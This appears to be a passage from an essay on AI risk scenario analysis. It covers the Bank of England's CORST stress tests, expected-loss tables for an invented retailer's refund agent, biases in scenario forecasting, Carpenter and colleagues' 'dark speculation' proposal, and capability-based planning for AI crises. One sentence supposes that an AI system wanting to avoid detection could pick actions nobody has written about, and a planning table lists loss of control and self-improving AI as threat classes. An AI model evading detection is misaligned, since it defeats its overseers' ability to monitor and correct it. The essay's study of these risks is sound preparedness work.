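The most developed part of the programme is a series of tests now called CORST, for cyber and operational resilience stress test. The first full test, in 2022, involved corrupted data in a retail payments scheme and led the Bank's Financial Policy Committee to revise its impact tolerance for payments. The next, in 2024, covered disruption to wholesale services, which financial firms provide to one another. If a firm has been hacked, others may cut their links with it to protect themselves, which can stop payments that the system needs. The 2024 test showed that participants needed to understand this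 better so that they could keep some connections open safely.

The 2026 test, launched in April, covers the failure of a cloud provider and other suppliers. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* page describes it as aligned with SIMEX26, an industry exercise. SIMEX26 is presumably the exercise in October in which the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, a body of firms and authorities, simulated disruption at a global cloud provider.

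The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described cyber and operational risks as a more prominent threat than before. It cited more sophisticated AI agents, better open-weight models and recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control groups of agents. The report also confirmed two further exercises, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). In December, financial authorities are due to practise coordinating their response to several simultaneous frontier-AI incidents. The 2027 CORST will then include a frontier-AI scenario to test how individual firms and the sector respond and restore their services.

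The Bank of England's system-wide exploratory scenario examines how banks, investors and other firms affect one another in a financial crisis. The current exercise covers private markets, such as private equity and private credit, and includes a fall in the value of AI companies. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that AI was one option for the next exercise, but the Bank hadn't decided (Claims Journal, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*, 2026).

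This was the position in early December 2026:

| Exercise | What it tests | Status |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 industry simulation | Disruption at a global cloud provider | Run |
| CORST 2026 | Failure of a cloud provider and other suppliers | Under way, with findings due in summer 2027 |
| Herding simulations, including Project Logos | Whether AI trading agents behave alike | Under way as research |
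| December 2026 exercise | How authorities coordinate during several frontier-AI incidents | Scheduled |
| CORST 2027 | How firms and the sector cope with a frontier-AI scenario | Planned |
| Next system-wide exploratory scenario | Possibly market turmoil caused by AI | Under discussion |

The exercise the industry completed this year covered a cloud outage. That is a reasonable stand-in for an outage at an AI supplier, because in both cases the service disappears and everyone notices. It is much less informative about a tampered model that keeps giving answers. The 2022 test of corrupted data is closer to that problem, although it covered payments rather than AI.

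The design of CORST also limits what the Bank can learn. Participation is voluntary, and the Bank invites the most important firms in rotation. Companies the Bank doesn't regulate can join as observers and advisers, so a cloud provider could watch a test of its own failure without having to show how quickly it would recover. The UK has a separate regime for overseeing suppliers critical to the financial system, but the Treasury hadn't yet placed any supplier under it when Breeden wrote in April.

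The tests are also slow compared with the technology. If the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling about every four months, it will double three or four times between the launch of the 2026 test and the publication of its findings. This delay matters more for the frontier-AI scenario planned for 2027 than for a cloud failure, and the Bank may have to update the frontier-AI scenario while the test is running.

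Firms can run their own tests without waiting for the Bank. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group has published two severe but plausible scenarios they can use, both about attackers using new AI technologies.

### Where the authorities differ

European and international authorities agree that reliance on the same suppliers is dangerous, but they don't describe the danger in the same way.

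The ESRB is the most pessimistic. It sees a structural increase in cyber risk with no fully effective remedy, and thinks attackers will have a "decisive" advantage in the short to medium term. The Bank of England leaves the outcome open and thinks it depends on how much the models improve, how quickly attackers get them and how quickly firms adapt.

The two bodies mostly agree about what holds defenders back. Banks have to test changes before making them, many run old systems that are hard to repair, and they rely on suppliers to produce patches. The ESRB thinks these constraints already outweigh the benefits of AI for defence, although it expects defenders to gain more in the long run. Its argument about timing seems persuasive to me, but the ESRB acknowledges that data on real-world use are limited.

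Access to the models also explains some of the difference. When the ESRB wrote its report, the leading developers were restricting their most capable cyber models, and banks in the EU had no guarantee of getting them. In the UK, the Bank started a forum in July where financial firms with access to advanced models could share what they learned.

In the foreword to the November edition of its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), the ECB warned that rising cyber threats and heavy reliance on "a small cluster of third-party providers" increase operational risk. It also warned that the valuations of AI companies depend on very ambitious earnings, while those companies are taking on more debt. A bank could therefore lose money on its loans to an AI supplier in the same week that the supplier's service failed. Separate teams usually handle credit risk and technology risk, so the bank might never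 have considered both losses in one scenario.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has concentrated on what individual institutions should do. In 2026 it consulted on sound practices for adopting AI responsibly, including some related to cyber risk. Good practice at each bank would help, but the ESRB argues that firms acting separately are unlikely to be enough when the weak point is a shared supplier or a widely used piece of free software. The ten retailers in the opening example could all follow excellent guidance on fallback arrangements and still choose the same standby agent. AIUC suggested to the FSB that institutions track how many others share their model, platform or data source. This would begin to address the problem, but institutions would need help from the supplier or a regulator to count the others.

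### Whether every firm should face the same scenario

Using the same scenario for every firm makes their results comparable but, as Buch said of European bank stress tests, may miss a particular firm's worst case. This problem is probably worse for scenarios involving AI suppliers, because two banks of the same size can depend on completely different ones.

Suppose one bank runs nearly everything on a large cloud provider, while another has its own data centres but relies on a small AI company to screen payments for fraud. The second bank would look much stronger in a test of a cloud failure, but the ranking would reverse in a test of a failure at the AI company, so neither result fairly measures which bank is more resilient.

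Alternatively, each firm could design its own scenario, as in the ECB's 2026 reverse stress test. That would reveal the small AI company if the bank was honest about its weaknesses. But if each firm imagines a different event, nobody learns what happens when they all ask for the same help. The shortage of standby agents in the opening example appears only if all ten retailers have the outage in the same week.

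The objection is therefore strong when a regulator uses the test to rank firms or decide whether one is safe, but much weaker when the purpose is to study contagion, because the test is then about how a common event spreads. CORST is mainly meant to study contagion, so a common scenario suits it, as long as nobody treats a good result as proof that a firm is ready for anything.

An authority could get much of the benefit of both approaches by running the test in two rounds. In the first, each firm would name the suppliers whose failure would hurt it most and describe its fallback for each one. The authority would then build the common scenario around a supplier that several firms had named, whether as a main supplier or a fallback. In the second, every firm would face that scenario and then add one further failure of its own choosing. The ECB found that banks' planned responses to a crisis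 overlapped, and this design would let the authority look for such overlaps deliberately.

The first round would need good records of who depends on whom. EU financial firms already have to keep a register of their technology suppliers under DORA, which would be a good start, but the ESRB notes that some firms are exempt and that the registers might not fully capture suppliers further down the chain. For example, two banks could list different AI companies without knowing that both use the same model.

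The hypothetical retailer has no regulator to organise any of this, but it can ask the second supplier how many of its standby clients also use the first.

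## Narratives, probabilities and point estimates

The invented retailer now has adverse, severe and compound scenarios and a loss for each. Its board may still want one figure that it can compare with other risks. The obvious candidate is the expected annual loss, which multiplies each loss by its chance of happening in a year and adds up the results:

| Scenario | Chance in a year (invented) | Loss | Chance × loss |
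|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse | 50% | $108,000 | $54,000 |
| Severe | 5% | $3,304,000 | $165,200 |
| Compound | 1% | $5,684,000 | $56,840 |
| Total | | | $276,040 |

The expected loss is about $276,000 a year. (This counts the severe and compound cases as separate events. If the 5% already included the compound case, the total would be $243,000.)

### What the expected loss leaves out

If at most one of the three cases happens in a year, the retailer's loss will never be exactly $276,000. It has a 44% chance of losing nothing, a 50% chance of losing $108,000 and a 6% chance of losing at least $3.3 million. A reserve of $276,000 would be more than it needs in most years, but would cover less than a tenth of a loss of $3.3 million or more.

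The figure also does little to help anyone fix the problem. Another retailer, whose agent approved nine or ten extra refunds every day, would have the same expected loss but need a different remedy. The invented retailer's problem is that its two agents read the same data feed and its standby may be unavailable when needed. Nobody could infer either fact from the $276,000 figure, but the scenarios include both because the writer had to explain at each step why a control failed.

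Managers who are judged on the expected loss could reduce it without fixing either weakness. Halving the chance of the adverse case would cut the expected loss by $27,000, compared with only $23,800 for making the standby agent perfectly reliable.

The table may also be missing rows. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) distinguish between not knowing how likely each listed event is and not having a complete list. Their example of a manageable risk is a new drug that might damage the liver. Doctors already know what liver damage looks like and what it costs, so they mainly need to find out how often the drug causes it. Carpenter and colleagues argue that many of the harms from the most advanced AI systems haven't happened yet and nobody has thought of them.

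An expected loss gives zero weight to anything missing from the list. The retailer's total, for example, leaves out losses from customers who print a postage label and keep the item.

Narratives can also be incomplete, and three detailed scenarios might distract a board from a fourth. But narratives are easier to correct than a figure like $276,000. Someone who works in the warehouse can read the severe case and point out that returns don't work that way, or that the same thing could happen with exchanges, but would probably struggle to raise a useful objection to the figure.

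### What a board can't decide without numbers

Suppose the retailer's board has read the scenarios and wants to fix both weaknesses, but can afford only one remedy this year. The first is the daily check of ten decisions against the returned goods, which would save about $3 million each time the feed was corrupted. The second is a contract with another supplier that makes the standby agent fully reliable. The costs are invented:

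| Remedy | Cost a year | Cut in expected loss | Worth buying if the event's chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily check of ten decisions | $73,000 | About $181,000 | 2.4% (corrupted feed) |
| Reliable standby | $60,000 | About $24,000 | 2.5% (feed and standby both fail) |

The scenarios make both remedies sound essential. The estimates favour the check, because it helps in every feed corruption, while the better standby helps only in the rare case where both systems fail. The last column is probably the most useful for a sceptical board, because its members only have to believe that the chance of feed corruption is above 2.4%, not that it is exactly 6% (5% plus 1%).

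Touzet and colleagues make the general version of this argument for advanced AI. They define risk modelling as scenario building combined with estimates of likelihood and harm, and argue that scenarios without estimates can't support real trade-offs. Estimates let decision-makers rank different risks and weigh them against benefits. They also show where in a scenario AI adds the most danger, and therefore where a safeguard would help most. Analysts can attach a confidence level to each estimate and correct it against later incidents. Touzet and colleagues also argue that numbers aren't enough without scenarios, because the test scores that AI developers publish measure what a model can do, and only a scenario can connect that to a harm.

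They don't claim that numerical methods are more accurate than verbal ones, and they warn that people give too much weight to figures that look precise. One of their examples is a model that treats every phishing attempt as an independent event with the same chance of success. Real attackers learn from their first 100 failures, so the model would underestimate the chance that an attempt eventually succeeds.

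A more basic objection is that a one-off event has no probability. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note that many people hold this view, while others reply that every event is unique in some way and that whether it counts as one-off depends on which events one groups it with. Their chapter is about making forecasts of unique geopolitical events more accurate. If some methods reliably produce better forecasts than others, the numbers must contain some information, however one defines probability. That is encouraging, but people who estimate the probability of AI catastrophes mostly won't find out soon whether they were right, as forecasters of elections and treaties do.

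### Better numbers than a point estimate

Many of the complaints about the $276,000 are complaints about point estimates, and a point estimate is only one kind of number. Touzet and colleagues describe a ladder of six levels, taken from the risk analyst Paté-Cornell, on which a point estimate is in the middle. The retailer's figures show what each level adds:

| Level | What the analyst produces | The invented retailer |
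|---|---|---|
| 0 | The hazard | The agent approves refunds it shouldn't |
| 1 | A worst case | $11.2 million, everything the agent could pay out in 14 days |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound | $5.7 million |
| 3 | A point estimate | $276,000 a year |
| 4 | A curve with the chance of losing at least each amount | 56% for $100,000, 6% for $3 million, 1% for $5 million |
| 5 | Several curves, which show how far experts or data sources disagree | One curve from finance, one from the operations manager, one from the supplier |

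At level 4 the board can see that nearly all the danger comes from a few very bad years. At level 5 it can also see whether the 6% estimate is widely shared or one person's guess. Neither level includes the shared feed, so the board still needs the scenarios.

For high-stakes decisions about AI, Touzet and colleagues recommend aiming for the upper levels. They suggest, for example, that developers model the risks of their own systems, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with preset limits before allowing a release. They leave the limits to policymakers, because how much risk is acceptable is not a technical question.

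They also looked at how five other fields combine estimates with tests that don't depend on probability. In nuclear power, engineers choose a fixed list of severe accidents, such as a break in a major coolant pipe, and must show that the plant would survive each one even if a safety system failed at the same time. The result is a pass or a fail, however unlikely the accident. Similarly, an aircraft must be able to climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off. The retailer did something similar when it checked its severe case against a limit of 10,000 wrong approvals.

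Such tests are limited because they cover only the accidents on the list. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a US nuclear plant, was a cascade of equipment failures and human errors that was hard to predict with the traditional method. A later method, probabilistic risk assessment, models thousands of possible sequences and estimates the likelihood and consequences of each. Nuclear regulators now require the fixed tests as a minimum and use the probabilistic method to find interactions that those tests miss. However, the US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight doesn't accept probabilistic assessments for certification because nobody can verify them.

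Every field had some mixture of the two, and Touzet and colleagues think AI should too. They argue that developers should have to prove that the probability of the most severe harms is zero. They accept that nobody can currently prove this for AI models, whose behaviour comes from training rather than a design engineers could check, and they call for more research on provably safe systems.

The case for a mixture is persuasive, but zero risk is a stricter standard than other industries seem to meet. Some aviation requirements, for example, set the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour, but not at zero. Until proofs exist, a rule that demanded them would in effect ban the systems it covered. Some people would welcome a ban, but it is a different policy from better risk modelling.

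### Bands for risks with no history

The aviation figure comes from *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), which tries to adapt the nuclear method to general-purpose AI. The original method depends on dividing a system into components. An engineer assessing a power grid can list the generators, lines and transformers, look up or model how often each fails, and combine the rates. A neural network has no comparable parts. It can also fail in ways its designers never considered, and tests can only establish a minimum for its capabilities, because a failed attempt to produce a dangerous behaviour doesn't prove that the system is incapable of it.

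Their replacement has three main elements:

- Assessors go through a list of the system's "aspects", such as its capabilities, its specialist knowledge and what it has access to, and ask what hazards lie close to each. This is meant to stop them from assessing only the risks that everyone already talks about.
- They trace pathways from those aspects to harm in society, working both forwards from the system and backwards from the harm.
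- They break complicated scenarios into smaller pieces, estimate each with the help of reference examples, and write down the evidence and assumptions.

A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card for the system.

Estimates in this method are bands, often a factor of ten wide, because there is no record from which to calculate anything finer. According to Touzet and colleagues' summary, the method has six levels of severity and nine of likelihood, and it calculates the chance of a harmful scenario as

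P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

A good reason for using bands is that multiplying estimates also multiplies their errors. If each of the three estimates were three times too high, which is easy to imagine, their product would be 27 times too high.

Bands represent uncertainty better than point estimates, but they can be too wide to settle the decision at hand. Suppose the retailer puts the chance of a corrupted feed between 1% and 10% a year and the loss between $1 million and $10 million. The expected annual loss is then between $10,000 and $1 million. The daily check pays for itself if the chance of corruption is above 2.4%, which is inside the band, so the board would have to look for more evidence or accept that it is making a judgement. The band would be precise enough for a choice between remedies that differ a hundredfold.

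### Why a detailed story seems more likely

People usually have to supply the estimates, whether points or bands, and they often do so after reading a scenario, which can distort their estimates. Adding a condition to an event can never make it more likely, since every corrupted feed caused by a software update is also a corrupted feed. Yet people often judge the more detailed event to be more likely, an error known as the conjunction fallacy.

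Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, demonstrated the conjunction fallacy with a description of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, but 85% chose it. Practising physicians made the same error when ranking a patient's possible symptoms. On average, 91% rated a combination of an unlikely and a likely symptom as more probable than the unlikely symptom alone.

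The studies closest to scenario analysis involved forecasts. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, and 245 students in Canada. One group estimated the chance that something would happen the following year. Another estimated the chance of the same outcome together with a possible cause:

| Outcome | Added cause | Outcome alone | With the cause |
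|---|---|---|---|
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations (forecasters) | Russia invades Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% (forecasters) | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people (students) | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers. The effect was smaller for oil, perhaps because a fall in consumption already makes people think of prices.

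People often judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone, and a causal link between the events seems to explain much of this error. When students compared "Mr F. has had a heart attack" with "Mr F. has had a heart attack and is over 55", 58% judged the second more probable. When the man over 55 was an unrelated Mr G., only 29% made the error. Causal detail in a scenario forces managers to give specific answers, but it probably also makes them think the event is more likely than it is.

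The main reply is that people may understand the question differently. When the choice is between "bank teller" and "bank teller and feminist", it is natural to read the first as "bank teller but not a feminist", which makes the popular answer reasonable. Dulany and Hilton (1991), in *Conversational Implicature, Conscious Representation, and the Conjunction Fallacy*, argued that the answer is a fallacy only if the person took "bank teller" to include both feminists and non-feminists.

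This probably explains some, but not all, of the result. Tversky and Kahneman tried the wording "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% still rated the narrower description as more likely. They also asked 62 of the physicians how they had read the question, and 60 said they had allowed for other symptoms. The forecasting studies avoid the problem because, as the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, each group of forecasters saw only one statement and had nothing to contrast it with.

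That design also has a limit, since no single forecaster gave contradictory answers. The estimates were so small that they differed by only a third of a percentage point, but even a small probability matters when the potential loss is large. If a detailed narrative raised the board's estimate of the severe case from 5% to about 17%, increasing it by the same factor as the invasion of Poland increased the forecasters' estimates, the retailer's expected loss would rise by nearly $390,000 without any new evidence.

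Changing the question can make this error less common. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students to bet on statements about Linda instead of judging their probability, the share who got it wrong fell to 56%. On a version that used ratings, 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses got it wrong. Asking for counts also helps a great deal. A facilitator could ask how many of 1,000 similar retailers would have a corrupted feed next year, and then how many of those would have it because of a software update. The second answer is unlikely to be larger than the first.

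Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome was feasible and help set bounds on its probability, but they objected to using them as the main way of estimating that probability. They also described a bias in the other direction, in which people overestimate the chance that a plan will succeed through a series of likely steps and underestimate the chance that it will fail in one of many unlikely ways. A retailer with one excellent scenario about its data feed could therefore worry too much about the feed and too little about everything else.

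### When experts imagine more futures

Writing several scenarios to counter that second bias can create a new one, because people tend to give an event a higher probability once they have unpacked it into its parts. Suppose a manager puts the chance of a corrupted feed at 5%. Asked separately about a bad software update, an attack, a mistake at a supplier and a failed move to a new database, the same manager might say 3% for each, which implies a combined chance of more than 11% if the causes are independent.

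Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political forecasting, asked political experts to imagine many scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy (summarised from his book by the economics website Econlib, 2006). Before the exercise, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. After the exercise on Canada, the average expert's probabilities added up to 158%. Each vivid path seemed plausible while the experts were thinking about it, and they struggled to keep all the alternatives in mind.

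The experts also became less accurate, because the exercise raised their probabilities for things that didn't happen. It most affected the specialists Tetlock called "foxes", open-minded people who draw on many ideas. The "hedgehogs", who interpret events through one big theory, dismissed the stranger scenarios and so avoided the error. This was surprising because foxes are normally the better forecasters. *Expert Political Judgment* describes them as readier to change their minds and to see the case for opposing outcomes. When a result surprised them, foxes changed their beliefs about 59% as much as the evidence warranted, and hedgehogs only 19%. The same openness to new ideas seems to have misled foxes into giving too much weight to scenarios that were only stories.

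There are some good replies to this. Dividing every answer by 1.58 would bring the total down from 158% to 100%, and a 30% estimate down to 19%, but this doesn't help if the exercise inflated some outcomes more than others. The evidence for a loss of accuracy comes from two topics, and an event that didn't happen may still have been fairly likely. The higher figure is also sometimes the better one. The manager who said 5% may have forgotten about suppliers, in which case 11% is an improvement.

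The finding also matters much less when nobody asks for a probability. Tetlock's experts were forecasting, whereas the retailer's tabletop exercise tested whether anyone would turn the agent off. An inflated sense of danger doesn't change who has the authority to do that. But people who have just spent an afternoon working through the scenario may overestimate how likely it is, so it would be safer to collect their estimates beforehand or to ask somebody else.

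### Separating the storytellers from the underwriters

The central proposal of *Dark Speculation*, by Carpenter and colleagues, is that one organisation write detailed stories about AI catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be.

One classification sorts catastrophes into three groups: those that have happened, those that have not happened but that someone has imagined and written down, and those that nobody has thought of. The third group's label is a Latin phrase meaning "God alone knows". An event can only move from unimagined to imagined to observed. People who wait for events to happen will eventually see every possible one, but only after suffering it. Writing scenarios is supposed to move events out of the third group sooner. It should also counter what Nassim Taleb called the Lucretius problem, the belief that nothing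 can be worse than the worst thing that has happened.

The US Treasury already does something similar for terrorism. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, it sends insurers a description of a hypothetical attack and requires them to estimate what they would have to pay. One scenario describes a car bomb that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta. It specifies the date, the street corner, the wind and the boundaries of the affected area. Insurers estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and claims by injured workers inside the zone. No such attack has taken place, so insurers could not have found the answer in their claims records.

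Carpenter and colleagues would turn this into a repeating process:

1. An agency, which could be public or private, writes one catastrophe narrative.
2. The underwriters estimate its probability over a given period and the loss if it happens.
3. Meanwhile, they update their estimates for events that have really occurred.
4. The agency combines the two sets of estimates into one measure of risk.
5. It publishes the narrative and the estimates, and then starts on another narrative.

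In their scheme, a good narrative lists, in order, what each person, machine and natural force does. It should also include at least one point where a different action would have prevented the loss, so that readers can look for a safeguard. The Atlanta story begins with the explosion and has no such point. That is fine for an insurer calculating its exposure, but it would be a poor model for an AI developer that wants to know what to change.

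The Treasury example supports only half of the proposal, because Treasury's data call asked insurers how much an attack would cost but not how likely it is. Insurers can look up which buildings and employees they cover in a given area, but they can't look up the probability of an event that has never happened. That probability is also the estimate most exposed to the biases that Tversky, Kahneman and Tetlock found.

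### The process-knowable risk estimator

Carpenter and colleagues use a mathematical model to show what the process gains. The financial position of whoever bears the risk changes over time as

X(t) = αt + σw(t) − (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N).

The first term is a steady trend and the second is ordinary random variation. The terms in brackets are jumps, or sudden catastrophic losses, which follow the compound Poisson model. Jumps occur λ times a year on average and have an average size of ξ, so the expected annual loss from them is λ × ξ. Dark speculation covers only the jumps and excludes slow changes by design.

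Under the model's assumptions, the total risk is the sum of the risks from observed, imagined and unimagined events. Nobody can estimate the last of these. The process-knowable risk estimator is the sum of the other two:

λ_O × ξ_O + λ_I × ξ_I,

where O stands for observed and I for imagined. If there are several kinds of event in a group, each adds a term of its own.

The comparison is with an analyst who relies on history and picks up only a share π of the imagined risk through casual thought. If π is zero, the analyst uses history alone. Relative to the estimator, this analyst's figure is off by

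(π − 1) × λ_I × ξ_I,

which is negative whenever π is below 1.

If the invented retailer had experienced the adverse case but only imagined the other two, its expected annual loss would be $54,000 based on history alone and $276,000 using the estimator, which includes the imagined cases. The standard deviation of annual losses would increase proportionally more, from about $76,000 to about $935,000, because it depends on the squares of the losses. A retailer that based its reserves on history alone would be badly unprepared.

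The model also covers an analyst who gets better at noticing imagined risks over time. In that case, organised speculation is most valuable at the beginning. The rule is to keep commissioning narratives as long as the next one costs less than the value of the better estimates, safeguards and future options it is expected to produce. This is sensible, though an agency would have to guess most of those values.

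### What the result depends on

The history-only analyst looks bad in this comparison largely because Carpenter and colleagues measure the analyst's error against the estimator, not against the true risk. The estimator includes everything the analyst counts plus some further losses, so the analyst's figure has to be lower. Whether it is also less accurate depends on how good the underwriters are.

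If the real chances of the retailer's severe and compound cases are a fifth of its estimates, at 1% and 0.2%, the true expected loss is about $98,000. The history-only figure of $54,000 is then $44,000 too low, while the estimator's $276,000 is $178,000 too high. Including imagined events gives a more accurate total than ignoring them only if their estimated expected loss is less than twice the true one. Adding an invasion of Poland to the scenario more than tripled the forecasters' estimates.

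Carpenter and colleagues allow for mistakes by underwriters, who never see the loss they are estimating. But in that part of the model the errors average out to zero, so they make the estimate less certain without pushing it up or down. The psychological evidence suggests that errors mostly go in the same direction. Carpenter and colleagues also write that even biased speculation evaluates risk better than none, provided it produces new scenarios. That seems right for finding dangers and possible safeguards, but doubtful for producing an accurate estimate.

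They discuss exaggeration separately, as "hyperanxiety". A story could be so frightening that its estimated loss leads a regulator to ban or delay a technology for no good reason. If the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, then in their model someone who ignored the story could do better. They propose keeping the two groups independent, so that the underwriters can read the story sceptically and give it a very low frequency. This relies on their assumption that underwriters correct more strongly as the story becomes more extreme.

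Independence should help with the problem Tetlock found, since his experts had imagined the scenarios themselves. Whether it would help with the conjunction fallacy is less clear, because the forecasters in Istanbul were affected by a single sentence about the Polish invasion that somebody else had written. An agency could guard against this by giving some underwriters only the outcome and others the full narrative. If the second group gave a higher probability, the agency would know that the narrative had raised it, and could use the first group's figure as a ceiling on the narrative's probability.

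Several other assumptions are convenient but unrealistic, as Carpenter and colleagues mostly acknowledge. Like any compound Poisson model, theirs treats catastrophes as independent, though they think a more complicated version could allow for attacks that cluster or damage that spreads. The model also assumes that nobody forgets a scenario and that decision-makers are risk-neutral, so they would be indifferent between a certain loss of $276,000 and the retailer's gamble. An AI system that wanted to avoid detection might choose an action that people hadn't written about, which is an argument for keeping some scenarios private, even though the process is built around publishing them. A long list of published scenarios could also make people overconfident that few remain unimagined.

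The proposal is still theoretical, and Carpenter and colleagues say the best way to find out whether it has any value is to try it. An insurer could run a modest trial on AI failures that are common enough to check, such as wrong refunds or deleted databases. It would commission narratives about these incidents, ask separate underwriters for one-year probabilities, and compare those probabilities a year later with actual claims and with a forecast based only on past claims. Bad results would be a strong reason not to rely on the underwriters, though good results wouldn't prove that they could price a catastrophe.

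## Turning scenario results into better preparation

The invented retailer learned three things from its scenarios, but they won't make it safer until somebody acts on them. Its staff audited refunds against the same records the agent reads, nobody could run refunds without an agent until people had met to discuss it, and its standby agent may be promised to nine other companies.

Many organisations seem to change little even after a real incident. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, reported on a survey of 3,221 executives at large employers in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. IBM, which sells AI governance software, commissioned the survey. Four in five executives said an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leaders in the past year. Of those, 40% said their organisation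 had changed its AI governance policy or framework in response. Some incidents only need a software fix, so the other 60% weren't necessarily negligent, but it would be surprising if most of their incidents held no lessons for governance.

### From a finding to a fix

Each gap needs one named owner, a deadline and a retest. For the invented retailer, the list could look like this:

| Gap | Owner | Deadline | Retest |
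|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors rely on the same records as the agent | Head of finance | 30 days | Plant two false returns among the day's ten physical checks and see whether staff raise the alarm |
| Nobody may turn the agent off without a meeting | Refunds executive | Next board meeting | Repeat the exercise with the deputies and time the decision |
| Ten retailers may share one standby agent | Operations manager | Before the contract renews | Have the second supplier run 10,000 requests while its other clients are also testing |

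The owner of a change has to be able to make it. If only the head of finance can sign supplier contracts, an operations manager who is assigned a contract change can only send reminders until the contract is renewed.

The retest is the step organisations are most likely to skip, because the job looks finished once there is a new procedure. The retest should be possible to fail. For example, it should check whether the deputy can turn the agent off within an hour, not just whether the procedure has been written. The second exercise should also differ slightly from the first, or the players may pass by remembering the answer.

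Missing the deadline should have a consequence, so the board should then have to either accept the risk in writing or restrict the agent, for instance by capping its daily payouts.

### Cygnus and the wrong pandemic

The UK government's pandemic planning shows what happens without this discipline. In October 2016, more than 900 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation set in the seventh week of a severe flu pandemic. The official report concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for the extreme demands of such a pandemic. For example, local responders doubted that social care could support the patients hospitals planned to discharge early.

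The government had not finished acting on many of the report's 22 detailed lessons when Covid-19 arrived in 2020, partly because it had moved staff to planning for a no-deal Brexit. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), in *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom*, found that the government had failed to learn enough from past exercises and outbreaks. It recommended that governments publish a report within three months of each exercise and, within six months, an action plan that states who will do what by when.

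The Inquiry also found that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic, so finishing the list would not have been enough. Flu was at the top of the national risk register from 2008 to 2020. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that the flu plans did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread the disease. A plan that relies on finding sick people works badly against such a virus. But extra hospital capacity or a working system of social care would have helped in either pandemic. This is a reason to judge a preparation by how many scenarios it helps in, as well as how well it suits the most likely one.

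### Rating capabilities instead of risks

Mengesha and colleagues tried to do this for AI crises in a pilot published in August 2026. They worked in a summer programme run by Arcadia Impact, a non-profit, and borrowed the method from defence and homeland security. Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those at the top. The researchers argue that this ranking fails under deep uncertainty, when experts can't agree on the probabilities or even on which events are possible. The UK's confidential risk assessment, for example, excludes emerging risks more than two years away. It is often easier to say what a government would need in a given crisis than how likely the crisis is.

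Their method has three parts: a library of scenarios, a set of ratings, and rules for turning the ratings into priorities.

The library covers four classes of threat. Within each class, the researchers chose three yes-or-no questions, or axes, and looked for a scenario to fit every combination of answers:

| Threat class | Axes |
|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | Is the capability concentrated in few hands? Is the harm tangible? Has the AI begun improving itself? |
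| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? Is the actor authorised to use the AI this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
| AI and biology | Is it intended? Is the use authorised? Is the capability concentrated? |
| AI and cyber attacks | Is it intended? Is the capability concentrated? Does the AI act without human approval? |

Three binary axes give 8 combinations per class, or 32 in total, though the paper gives the library's size as 28 in one place and 29 in another. Where several scenarios fitted a combination, the researchers preferred the more severe. They aimed for variety rather than likelihood. A lack of variety can distort preparation. Of the 15 national planning scenarios that US officials used in the 2000s, 12 involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards terrorism.

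A capability is an action paired with a target, such as "contain" and "computing power". The researchers listed 65. For each capability in each scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions, called gates, and gives two scores:

- **Applicable:** does the scenario create a need for it?
- **Deployable:** could a competent government put it together in time without having prepared?
- **Necessary:** would the response fail without it, because nothing could replace it?
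- **Effectiveness:** from 1 (negligible) to 3 (changes the course of the crisis).
- **Externalities:** the harm done by using it, from 1 (only money and effort) to 3 (severe or long-lasting harm, or harm to people who were barely at risk).

Each scenario also has a severity from 1 (national) to 3 (existential, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future).

Timing affects the ratings a lot, so raters split the scenario into a series of moments. They rate the capability at the earliest moment that meets three conditions: the scenario needs the capability, a well-meaning government would know that it should act, and the action could still reach its target. They write down their reasons before giving a score.

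A government then picks a decision rule and counts the share of scenarios in which each capability satisfies it:

| Rule | Condition | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Applicable, effectiveness at least 2, externalities at most 2 | Help in many futures without backfiring |
| Decisive-only | Effectiveness 3, externalities at most 2 | Changing the outcome |
| Do-no-harm | Effectiveness at least 2, externalities 1 | Help that costs only money and effort |
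| Load-bearing | Necessary, effectiveness at least 2 | Things nothing else can replace |
| Worst-case | As load-bearing, but only where severity is 3 | Insurance against the very worst |

None of the rules uses a probability or adds the scores together. This is deliberate, because a total could hide that a very effective measure also does serious harm.

### A matrix small enough to work by hand

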